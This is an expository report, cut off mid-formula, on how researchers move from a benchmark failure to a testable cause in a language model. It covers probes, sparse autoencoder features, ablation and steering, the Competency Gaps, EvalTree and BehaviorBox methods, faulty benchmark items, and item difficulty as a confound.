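# Causal validation of model weaknesses: from a benchmark failure to a cause that can be repaired

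## What separates a symptom from a cause in a language model

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue a text one piece at a time. Researchers score such models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and a low score on some kind of question points to a weakness. Researchers can't tell from the score alone what causes the weakness or how to repair it. In causal validation, they test a suspected cause by changing it and checking whether the failure changes too. Language models suit such experiments because an experimenter with access to the model can read and overwrite every number in it while it runs. But the models are hard to interpret, because few of those numbers mean anything on their own.

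### One wrong answer, several possible causes

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five small models a list with the word "apple" written ten times and asked how often it appeared. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B answered 8, and the larger Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. "Answers 8 when the list holds ten apples" is a symptom, meaning a pattern of wrong outputs that a test reveals, described without saying what produces it. At least five causes could produce this symptom.

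The test itself could be wrong. If the answer key has a typing error, the model needs no repair and the benchmark does.

The prompt format could be at fault. When Venkatesh put commas between the apples, Llama-3.2-3B answered 10, and line breaks or vertical bars worked as well. Anyone who only needs that count from that model can add the commas and stop there. Llama-3.2-1B went on answering 8. (For a third failing model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper reports a success with commas in one place and a failure in another.)

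A model that fails a question may lack what the question requires, in which case it needs more training data, a larger size or a different design. Or it may hold the information and fail to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as stored if the model can supply it when shown the original Wikipedia passage up to that point. For example, a model that cannot say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club has still stored the fact if it can complete the passage with "Oasis". By this measure GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts, yet frontier models failed to recall 25–33% of the facts without intermediate reasoning. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not produce directly. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, since a fact counts as stored if the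 model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions about the fact correctly. Even so, the right repair for most of these errors seems to be better post-training or time to reason, rather than more pretraining.

Finally, some other computation in the model could push a wrong answer above the right one, in which case the repair would be to weaken that computation. Venkatesh favours this explanation for the apples, and testing it requires examining the model's internal computations.

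### Activations, layers and logits

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, 16 of them in Llama-3.2-1B. Each layer updates them in two steps: attention moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) reworks each token's list separately. The numbers at one layer and one token, while the model processes a particular text, are an activation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the process as

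$$a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}\big(a^{(l-1)}\big)$$

where $a^{(l)}$ stands for the activations at layer $l$ and $f^{(l)}$ for the computation that the layer performs. Each layer works from the output of the one before, so an edit at one layer can affect everything after it.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final activation by a fixed matrix and obtains one score for every token it could write next. These scores are logits. A further formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities, and a higher logit always gives a higher probability. For a question with a known answer, the most useful number is the margin, which Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, compute for multiple-choice questions:

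$$m = L(\text{correct}) - L(\text{strongest wrong})$$

Here $L$ is the logit of an answer, and the right answer wins when the margin is above zero. Accuracy counts margins of −0.1 and −6 both as errors, so an edit that very nearly repairs an answer raises the margin without improving accuracy. Definitions of the margin vary a little. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average logit of the two strongest wrong answers.

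Venkatesh examined the middle layers with two tools. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, fitted after the model is trained to predict a quantity. In Llama-3.2-1B, probes recovered the number of apples almost perfectly from the first layer onward. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to an earlier layer to show which answer the model would give if it stopped there. With this tool, the top-ranked number was 12 before the MLP in layer 14 and 8 after it. Venkatesh concludes that the model has the right count and that this MLP overwrites it.

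That is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Venkatesh ran this analysis on single prompts, and the number going into the MLP was 12, which is also wrong. The probe's prompts differed only in the number of apples, so a probe could have done equally well by detecting prompt length. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) tested seven larger models on lists of different words. When a model answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the true count 85–96% of the time. But a probe fitted on lists of 3 to 10 items failed on every list of 11 to 15, so what it detects isn't a general-purpose counter.

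### How a sparse autoencoder divides an activation

One number in an activation rarely stands for one idea. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary. Its decoder adds the entries back together, each in proportion to its strength. In the notation of Nourbakhsh and colleagues:

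$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

The $W$ and $b$ terms are numbers that the SAE learns, $\sigma$ is a function that keeps strengths from falling below zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. Each dictionary entry is a feature. Feature $i$ has a strength $z_i$ on each token and a direction $d_i$ in activation space, which is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. A common training objective is to make this quantity small:

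$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term grows when the copy is poor. The right-hand term adds up the feature strengths, so the SAE does best by leaving most features at zero. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much the right-hand term counts relative to the left.

The SAE's copy $\hat{x}$ is never exact. The reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$ can contain information that the model uses, so the SAE's dictionary is at best an incomplete list of the model's features.

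SAE features don't come with labels, so another language model usually reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description of it. Joshi and colleagues point out that a good description predicts when the feature activates but doesn't establish how the feature affects the output. They also cite evidence that automatic descriptions can score well on random structure. Both limitations matter for any method that uses SAE features to find model gaps, such as Competency Gaps. A model gap is a concept, represented by a feature, on which the model scores poorly across benchmark items.

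### Changing the model to find a cause

An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's activations, weights, training data or input, made to see what follows. Ablation sets a feature's strength to zero or to its average. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. One formula covers both:

$$x' = x + (\tau - z_i)\,d_i$$

where $\tau$ is the strength that the experimenter wants: zero, the average, or something above the present value.

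Activation patching replaces activations from one run of a model with those from a run on a different input. In a study of letter counting, Datta and colleagues run a model on "The number of a's in apple is" and on the same sentence about p's. They copy activations from one run into the other and measure how much of the lost margin returns. Trying every possible edit takes a long time, so researchers often begin with attribution, which uses gradients to estimate how much a specified small edit would change an output.

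In this report, X causes Y if changing X, with other things held fixed, changes Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out this interventionist view and the cases that show why other things must be held fixed. A falling barometer predicts a storm because air pressure drives both, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. In a benchmark, item difficulty can be a similar confound, a third factor that affects both of the things being compared. Hard questions might activate a feature and also produce wrong answers, even if the feature has no effect on the answers.

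An intervention can still mislead if it changes the outcome by a route other than the one being tested. A patient who takes a useless drug, for example, may recover through the placebo effect. The intervention therefore has to be "surgical", meaning that any effect on Y must run through X. A similar problem arises in SAE experiments when an experimenter ablates a feature and then feeds the model the SAE's reconstructed activation. The model loses both the feature and the reconstruction error, and either loss could explain a changed answer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends adding the error back. The formula above keeps the error because it starts from the original $x$ and moves only along $d_i$.

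Joshi and colleagues use a model's refusal of harmful requests to explain what each kind of evidence can establish. If an activation predicts refusal, refusal can be read from that layer. If overwriting the activation changes how often the model refuses, the edit has an effect on the tested prompts. Neither result establishes that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, meaning the internal computation through which the unmodified model produces its output. These results also don't show how the model would have responded to one particular prompt it failed to refuse if a change had been made. That requires stronger evidence than an average over many prompts.

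Venkatesh ablated the suspect MLP in Llama-3.2-1B by setting its output to zero. With 12 or 15 apples in the question, the model's answer changed from 8 to 16. With ten, it stayed at 8, and with eight, it changed from the correct answer to 7. The block therefore influences some answers, but judged by the answer alone, the experiment doesn't show that it causes the failure on the original ten-apple question. Other parts of the network may produce the same wrong number. The evidence is stronger for the corresponding block in Llama-3.2-3B. Replacing its output with an average moved the margin toward the correct answer at every length tested and changed the ten-apple answer from 14 to 11.

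### Causes in the training data

A model's failure can also be traced back to its training data, which shaped the weights that now produce the wrong answer. The data and the weights are both causes in the interventionist sense, but they are tested differently. Researchers test the data by changing it and training again, and they test the weights by changing the running model. The repairs differ too, because deleting a bad document from the training data doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

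Finding one of these causes does not reveal the other. Ait Hou and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models often report an odd-length list as having a nearby even number of items. The base version of the 32-billion-parameter model, before instruction tuning, scored 47 percentage points higher on even lengths than on odd ones, and the tuned version scored 77 points higher. Tuning therefore seems to strengthen a bias that was already there. They also searched for the source of the errors in OLMo 2, another open model, which favours a few mid-sized numbers. They counted how often integers occur in 50,000 training documents and checked whether the preference data favoured the model's usual wrong answer. Neither check explained the errors.

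The opposite mistake is to infer a mechanism from a pattern in the data. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the Spanish masculine "el". It might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be ordinary grammar. Because doctors and men always coincide in the training texts, distinguishing these explanations requires other sentences, such as ones about female doctors or men in other jobs.

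### Five claims that need different evidence

A report that "feature X causes the model's weakness at Y" usually contains several of these claims at once:

1. The weakness is real. This takes sound test items, and enough of them to exclude chance.
2. A feature predicts the weakness. The prediction has to hold on items that played no part in choosing the feature, and it has to beat simpler predictors.
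3. Editing the feature changes the output. This takes an intervention, with comparison edits of similar size to other features.
4. The unmodified model fails through that feature. An edit can open a route that the model never uses by itself, so this claim needs evidence about ordinary, unedited runs.
5. Changing the feature repairs the failure at acceptable cost. Here what counts is new failing items that come out right, set against items that used to be right and no longer are.

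Finding a feature that predicts errors, or even one that affects the margin, often doesn't lead to a repair, though people easily assume it will. In two Gemma 3 models, Nourbakhsh and colleagues found features that predicted wrong answers. Editing these features moved the margin more than editing random features did, but it corrected few answers. A repair can also break more answers than it fixes. When Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of a late MLP in Qwen 2.5-32B, they fixed 84 answers and broke 182.

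A repair can succeed without an explanation of how the unmodified model fails. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature can remain useful for controlling a model after its mechanistic interpretation has failed. Some repairs need neither a feature nor an internal edit. For example, asking Qwen 2.5-32B, Gemma 2-27B and OLMo 2-32B to write out the items before giving the total brought each to roughly 97–100% accuracy on the lists tested. Conversely, there is evidence that locating a mechanism does not predict where an edit will succeed.

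A targeted repair, which aims to fix a single cause and leave other behaviour intact, must meet a higher standard. Lee and colleagues say that a falsifiable debugging claim needs a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. They argue that many proposed features do not qualify, because editing one feature often changes several behaviours, and the same edit can work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features can also shift the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. They think the standard can be met, and cite a case in which promoting features related to regular expressions improved a model's code on tasks that needed them.

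In the counting experiments, Ait Hou and colleagues could not reliably predict which models an edit would help. A late-MLP edit corrected 20–25% of the odd-length failures in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma 2-27B, even though Gemma makes the same odd-to-even mistake. They then set a rule in advance to predict where the edit would help. The rule predicted almost no benefit for Mistral-Small-24B, but the edit corrected 28% of its failures.

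The criterion for success must also be set in advance. Venkatesh judged the edit to Llama-3.2-1B by whether the answer became correct, and the edit to Llama-3.2-3B by whether the margin improved. An answer of 11 for ten apples fails the first standard but counts as progress on the second.

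## Finding a weakness with sparse autoencoder features

The counting experiments started from a failure that the researchers had already picked out. A developer often has only a model and its benchmark results, and doesn't know which kinds of question the model gets wrong. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (December 2025, revised June 2026), Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues cite a model that scored 54% overall on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but from 27% to 74% on individual topics. Topic labels revealed that spread, but people usually have to write such labels by hand, and they won't reveal a weakness that cuts across topics. Bohacek and colleagues' method, called Competency Gaps, sorts the questions by the model's SAE features instead.

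### From feature strengths to a score for each concept

A "concept" in this method is one SAE feature together with its automatic label. The calculation begins with a single test item. The researchers run the model on the question, add up the feature's strength over all the tokens, and divide by the number of tokens:

$$\tilde{s}_{c,i} = \frac{1}{|x_i|}\sum_{j} \text{SAE}(x_{i,j}, c)$$

Here $c$ is the concept, $x_i$ is the text of item $i$, and $x_{i,j}$ is its $j$-th token. A ten-token question gets 0.8 if the concept has strength 8 on one token and 0 on the others, or strength 0.8 on every token. On the main benchmarks the text is only the question, so the number describes the model's activations while it processes the question, not while it generates an answer.

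Next they average the model's scores on a benchmark, giving each item a weight equal to the concept's activation on it:

$$\chi^{(b,c)}_{\text{model}} = \frac{\sum_i m_b(i)\,\tilde{s}_{c,i}}{\sum_i \tilde{s}_{c,i}}$$

where $m_b(i)$ is the model's score on item $i$ of benchmark $b$, from 0 for wrong to 1 for right. Suppose a benchmark has three items, the concept's activations on them are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the model gets the first wrong and the other two right. Then

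$$\chi = \frac{0.8 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1}{0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1} = 0.2$$

Plain accuracy on the same items is 0.67. The concept's score is lower because the model failed the one item on which the concept was strongly active. If all three activations were ten times smaller, the score would still be 0.2. So a feature that is barely active anywhere can get the same score as one that is strongly active on many questions.

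The third step is to average the concept's scores over the benchmarks in which it is active at all. Each benchmark counts equally, so one with three relevant items has as much influence as one with three thousand.

Finally, the researchers flag the lowest-scoring concepts as model gaps. The December version sets the threshold at $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007. Taken literally, this includes only concepts for which the model got nearly every relevant item wrong. Yet the same version reports more than 8,000 gaps for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and more than 10,000 for Google's Gemma 2 2B, whose SAE has a little over 16,000 features. One of Gemma's gaps is "dates and time references within text", and Gemma would have to fail almost every question containing a date to score below 0.007 on it. The researchers probably used a looser threshold for these counts, so it is safer to use the scores to rank concepts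 than to decide whether each one is a gap.

The same activations also reveal benchmark gaps, which are concepts that the tests barely cover. With Llama's SAE, 314 concepts were missing from all ten main benchmarks, and every benchmark except one lacked at least 30% of the SAE's concepts. A concept that no item activates has no performance score, so the method can't find a weakness there.

### What it found

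The first version of *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* covered the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The ICML 2026 version adds Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B and a Llama 8B model that DeepSeek trained to reason at length, so it covers five open models, along with more than a dozen benchmarks. The ten main benchmarks test factual accuracy (Natural Questions, Vectara), mathematics (GSM8K, MATH), reasoning (AGIEval, LogicBench, SocialIQA, WinoGrande) and social bias (BBQ, CrowS-Pairs). The researchers also analysed Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, by scoring a win as 1 and a loss as 0. For Llama 3.1 8B, they used an SAE that Goodfire had trained on layer 19.

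Llama did best on concepts about programming and eagerness to help, such as "Assistant expressing commitment to help or do its best". The concepts it did worst on included "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests" and one about keeping professional boundaries. Bohacek and colleagues interpret this as a tendency towards sycophancy, or agreeing with users and pleasing them. They also list weak concepts for time (historical dates, cooking times), palindromes, the addition sign, and "intuitive understanding". They consider the weakness in "intuitive understanding" a new finding, and the others confirmation of weaknesses that other researchers had already noticed.

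The low score for refusal is weak evidence that Llama is bad at refusing, because none of the ten main benchmarks tests whether a model declines requests. The score shows only that Llama tended to give wrong answers to questions about facts, mathematics, reasoning or bias when a feature with a refusal label was active. Features about refusal and boundaries are also among those that the benchmarks activate least, so their scores rest on little evidence. Bohacek and colleagues suggest that developers may neglect what benchmarks cover poorly. This could be true, but poor coverage would also make extreme scores more common by itself.

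Other labels raise the same difficulty. One of Llama's gaps is "Image contrast adjustments in photo editing and computer vision", although the model only handles text. The researchers found image-editing metadata, Photoshop scripts and tutorials in the texts behind such concepts. The label therefore names a subject that comes up in the text, and the model can fail a question on that subject for any reason. The full label of the palindrome concept is "Code examples and explanations of palindrome checking algorithms", which is very different from reversing the letters of a word. A feature that is active on plus signs will also be active in algebra problems where the addition is the easy part.

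### Agreement with other methods

As further support, Bohacek and colleagues compared their gaps with the weaknesses found by two systems that test a model only from outside. One is garak, a kit of prompts for finding security and safety failures, and the other is AutoDetect, in which three language-model agents write questions, grade the answers and look for weak spots. Because the systems use different categories, a language model matched each garak and AutoDetect category to SAE concepts. Competency Gaps recovered 42 of the 43 weaknesses that AutoDetect found in Llama and all 43 that it found in Gemma.

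The agreement with AutoDetect is almost no evidence that Competency Gaps can tell weak areas from strong ones, because a method that flags everything will recover every known weakness. Of AutoDetect's 116 categories, Competency Gaps flagged 115 for Llama and all 116 for Gemma, including 73 for each model that AutoDetect had not flagged. The comparison with garak has the same problem, where it flagged 9 of the 11 categories compared for Llama and all 11 for Gemma.

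The ranking of individual concepts could still be informative, since some concepts within a flagged category scored well and others badly, but the comparison doesn't test that ranking.

### Robustness tests that leave the model alone

To test whether the scores are stable, the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20% of each benchmark's items. The performance scores had a standard deviation of 0.014 for Llama and 0.012 for Gemma, and the coverage scores 0.025 and 0.011. These deviations are small, but the test is weak because the repeated runs share most of their items. For an ordinary average, dropping a random fifth of the items produces only about half the spread of drawing a new set of questions. A single figure for the whole dictionary also doesn't show how stable the score is for concepts that are active on only a few items, which are the most likely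 to rank at the bottom.

In another test, Bohacek and colleagues took the 100 best and the 100 worst concepts and removed the 100 items on which these were most active, less than 1% of the data. Removing the items tied to Llama's best concepts lowered the median concept score by 0.6% on average, and removing those tied to its worst concepts raised it by 1.3%. For Gemma, the score fell by 0.8% and rose by 0.5%, respectively. They call this an "adversarial ablation", but they removed test items and did not ablate any feature inside the model.

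In the three-item example, deleting the item that the model got wrong raises the concept's score from 0.2 to 1. The model and its answers to the remaining questions haven't changed. The score rises because a low value has dropped out of a weighted average. The same would happen if the answers came from coin tosses, since some concepts would score low by luck and deleting their wrong answers would raise the median. The deletion test is a useful check that the score responds to the right items, but it can't provide evidence about the mechanism.

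### Scoring Llama with Gemma's features

The most revealing robustness test combined Llama's right and wrong answers with activations from Gemma, using Gemma's own SAE, so $m_b(i)$ came from Llama and $\tilde{s}_{c,i}$ from Gemma. The distribution of scores had a similar shape and median to the one from Llama's own features, and the extremes had similar themes. Legal reasoning and JavaScript were near the top with Llama's features, as were legal cases and programming keywords with Gemma's. At the bottom were differentiation and explanations of how long things take with one SAE, and numerical values and dates with the other.

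Bohacek and colleagues conclude that the method is stable and can work on a model that has no SAE. Both conclusions are reasonable, although the team matched the themes by comparing labels and did not measure how well the two rankings agree. But the result also counts against a causal reading. Llama does not use Gemma's features in its computation, so they can't cause its failures. If they sort those failures into much the same themes as Llama's own features do, the sorting depends largely on what the questions are about, and any network that represents the subject of a text could do it.

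Llama may have learned features that resemble Gemma's, and some of these may contribute to its errors. But because of the swap, a low concept score is roughly what we would expect whether or not the feature contributes.

### Limits, and what to do with a gap

The researchers acknowledge several of these limits. The method can't detect a weakness in a concept that is missing from the SAE's dictionary. The automatic labels have no ground truth to check against, and retraining an SAE can produce different features. A general feature can also fail to activate on particular words because a narrower feature activates instead, so some relevant items lose their weight in the score. The June version adds that activation isn't the same as capability and that the method doesn't control for item difficulty, a possible confound. For example, one of the worst concepts for DeepSeek's model was "boxed numerical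 answers in a mathematical context", and a box around the final answer is the standard format of competition problems.

The December version defined a model gap as a case where the model has a "flawed or partial" internal representation that it can't apply. The score doesn't support this definition, because a model can represent something well and still answer wrongly. For example, Calderon and colleagues found facts that models had stored but failed to recall.

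The two versions also recommend different next steps. The December workflow for evaluating a model ended with a loop of finding the weak concepts, adding benchmarks that cover them, and retraining the model on data for the gap until the scores look right. The June workflow ends with identifying and analysing the gap, which fits the evidence better. A developer who accepted "image contrast adjustments" as the weak concept would collect texts about photo editing, which would help little if the failed questions were simply hard ones that happened to mention Photoshop. Retraining may still help in other cases, and developers can try it without knowing the mechanism, but then the test is whether the model improves on new questions.

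The June version still overstates its causal evidence. A table comparing Competency Gaps with garak, AutoDetect and a method called EvalTree lists "causal validation" for Competency Gaps alone, and defines it as verifying the causes of a weakness, "enabling targeted interventions rather than just symptom detection". The "Causal Validation" appendix describes a test of two prompt wordings, with results of 80% and 30% over ten runs each. Rewording a prompt is an intervention on the input, so if the difference held up over more runs, it would show that wording affects the outcome. It wouldn't show that the effect runs through the feature in question, because nobody edited a feature.

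The method does help with causes when the features come from the model's own SAE, because an experimenter can then ablate or steer any weak concept on the list. Elsewhere in the paper, Bohacek and colleagues describe their use of SAEs as "unsupervised hypothesis discovery", which is a fair description.

### Two methods that don't use the model's activations

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds weaknesses from the questions and scores alone. A language model writes a short description of the capability that each item requires, such as working out an angle with trigonometry. A second program turns the descriptions into lists of numbers so that similar descriptions are close together. A clustering algorithm then splits the items into groups and keeps splitting the groups until each item is by itself. This produces a tree, and the language model summarizes the capability at every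 branching point, or node.

The search for weaknesses starts at the top of the tree. The user picks an accuracy $\tau$ that would be acceptable, and at each node a binomial test gives the probability of doing this badly if the true accuracy were $\tau$:

$$p = \sum_{k=0}^{s} \binom{n}{k}\,\tau^k (1-\tau)^{n-k}$$

where $n$ is the number of items under the node and $s$ the number that the model got right. With $\tau = 0.5$ and 20 items, 5 right answers give a $p$ of about 0.02 and 6 give about 0.06, so at the usual 5% level only the first result counts as a weakness. A node must pass this test, and so must every branch directly below it that has enough items. Otherwise the search moves further down. This rule prevents the method from reporting "algebra" when the model does arithmetic well and fails only at abstract algebra. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of nodes they test,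 and leave the user to allow for this when choosing $\tau$.

Using their method on MATH, they found that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of questions right on combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% on geometry with trigonometry. They also report that training data chosen using such weaknesses improved models more than generic data did.

Bohacek and colleagues ran EvalTree on their five models. Gemma 2 2B, which got only 5.3% of MATH right, had just 4 weakness profiles across the range of thresholds, while Llama 3.1 8B, which got 42.7% right, had 71. The stopping rule probably explains the difference. When a model fails nearly everywhere, broad nodes near the top of the tree already qualify as weaknesses, so the search goes no deeper. At the strictest threshold, Llama and Qwen3-4B had the same first weakness, which was advanced techniques for functions, patterns and sequences. The two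 models come from different companies but may share a fault, or the questions at that node may just be hard. EvalTree defines a weakness as low performance on a group of items, so its output describes a symptom well but doesn't identify the cause.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two language models on how well each predicts the words of existing texts. Its SAE has 3,000 features and learns to reconstruct a list of 770 numbers for each word in a sample of about 80 million. Of these numbers, 768 represent the word in its context and come from a separate network, Longformer, rather than from the activations of the models being compared. The other two are the probabilities that the models gave the word, scaled up enough to affect what the SAE learns. The researchers keep a feature if, on the words that activate it most, the models' probabilities typically differ by more than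 0.1 or by a factor of more than about 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels the features and checks the labels, and the researchers correct or discard bad labels.

The features can be very specific. Meta's Llama 2 7B and its chat-tuned version differ on "were" after "if you", and on double commas in parish records. Larger models do better on archaic spelling and dialect. Tjuatja and Neubig found the most features when they compared Llama 2 with OLMo 2 at the same size, although the two models predicted text almost equally well overall. They tested eight of these differences by letting the 13-billion-parameter models write freely. For six of them, the model that was better at predicting a string also wrote it significantly more often. This is stronger evidence than Competency Gaps offers, because the predictions held on text that wasn't used to find the features.

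Tjuatja and Neubig call BehaviorBox a tool for generating hypotheses, and it does not identify the cause of a difference between models. For instance, Llama 2 predicts runs of tabs better than OLMo 2. Its training texts may have contained more of them, or the measured difference may come from tokenization. The two models divide text into tokens differently, and Tjuatja and Neubig warn that combining token probabilities into word probabilities can then add noise. An experimenter cannot decide between these explanations by editing the tab feature, because its direction exists only in the space of Longformer's embeddings and the two models' probabilities, not inside Llama 2 or OLMo 2.

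## Ruling out chance, item difficulty and faults in the test

Before editing any feature, it makes sense to check whether a low score on a concept such as dates or palindromes comes from faulty items, hard questions, the format or a few unlucky answers. If a question has no right answer, for example, editing features can't show why the model misses it. The check for faulty items comes first because they distort every later comparison, and the check for chance comes last because the best test for it needs questions that the earlier checks didn't use.

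### Faulty questions, keys and graders

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a problem and writes a fix, which counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task and found material faults in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a working fix with any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention.

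The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. But anyone looking for weaknesses starts from the failed items, where the faults are concentrated. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the company later found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

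Expert authorship doesn't prevent such errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 on 12 June, together 42% of the original 350. Before the correction, Epoch's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* had estimated a ceiling on what models could solve. The share of problems GPT-5 solved levelled off below 50% over 32 runs, and all the available models and runs together solved 57%. The faulty problems may account for some of that apparent ceiling.

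The grader can also be at fault. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to examine 250 questions, drawn from four benchmarks, that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The physicists attributed 143 failures to the question or its key, 95 to the grader and 12 to the model. In one case the grader gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same quantity. One of the model's 12 errors was on a question that asked for the sum of three symmetry factors. On all four attempts, the model correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128 but added their reciprocals instead. Nothing in the question explains this error, so its cause is worth tracing.

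These proportions come from a very strong model. If 10 of 100 questions are faulty, they explain all the failures of a model that answers the rest correctly, but at most a sixth of the failures of a model that fails 60. Most of Llama 3.1 8B's errors on MATH therefore probably come from the model rather than the test. Faulty questions may also matter little when the aim is to compare models. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a model-based audit of a medical benchmark, removing 125 flagged questions raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points and left their order almost unchanged. Faulty questions matter more for the score of a single concept, because two wrong answer keys can decide that score if the concept is active on only five questions.

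Checking every item by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers often start with those where models' answers differ from the answer key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a manual check of statistics questions that at most one model answered correctly. The check found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a larger study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who gave 12 models 5,406 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects. On 69 questions, all 12 models agreed on an answer that contradicted the key, and the key was wrong in at least 63 of them. But the models unanimously contradicted only 34 of 85 keys that an earlier expert review had corrected, so checking only unanimous disagreements would have missed about 60% of the known errors.

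Models also share mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku both failed 15 of 46 science questions and picked the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice the rate expected by chance. When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the question is worth checking, but their agreement alone doesn't justify changing the key.

Some items have a correct answer key but still measure the wrong thing. BBQ, one of the benchmarks in the Competency Gaps analysis, tests for social bias with questions that don't give enough information to answer them. For example, the model is told that John and Mary are going to the gym and must say who is stronger, and the right answer is that we don't know. In TecnoAndroid's *Benchmark IA sotto accusa*, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford objects that an unbiased model can fail because it doesn't notice that information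 is missing, while a biased model can pass because it does. A low score on such items might therefore reflect poor reading rather than bias.

Faults in a test can also hide a weakness. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included a detail from the software's later release notes. Audits that cover only failed items will miss cases like this.

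### Difficulty as a confound

Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 40% of hard ones, whatever they are about. A benchmark has 200 questions, and 100 of them involve a concept such as dates. Of these 100, 80 are hard and 20 are easy. Of the other 100, 20 are hard and 80 are easy.

| | Dates present | Dates absent |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 32 of 80 right (40%) | 8 of 20 right (40%) |
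| Easy questions | 18 of 20 right (90%) | 72 of 80 right (90%) |
| All questions | 50 of 100 right (50%) | 80 of 100 right (80%) |

The overall score is 30 percentage points lower on questions with dates because more of those questions are hard. Within each difficulty level, the model scores the same with and without dates, so the gap is not evidence of a weakness with dates.

The table uses stratification, which compares scores within each difficulty level. Averaging the gaps within levels gives one adjusted gap, which here is zero. Matching pairs questions that contain the concept with equally difficult questions that don't. This example allows 20 hard pairs and 20 easy pairs, and the model scores 65% in both groups. Matching is easy to understand, but it wastes data, leaving out 60 of the 80 hard questions about dates. With either method, part of the false gap will remain if the levels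 are too coarse, for example if the hard questions about dates are harder than the other hard questions.

The adjusted gap depends on how researchers measure difficulty. If they call a question hard whenever the model under test gets it wrong, the model scores 0% on hard questions and 100% on easy ones by definition, with or without dates. The adjusted gap is then always zero, whether or not the weakness is real. A milder version of this problem occurs when the difficulty rating comes from repeated attempts by the same model.

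Ratings from people avoid this, and so do ratings from other models. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, ran 24 models on 500 MMLU questions and fitted, among others, a standard formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{model } m \text{ gets item } i \text{ right}) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

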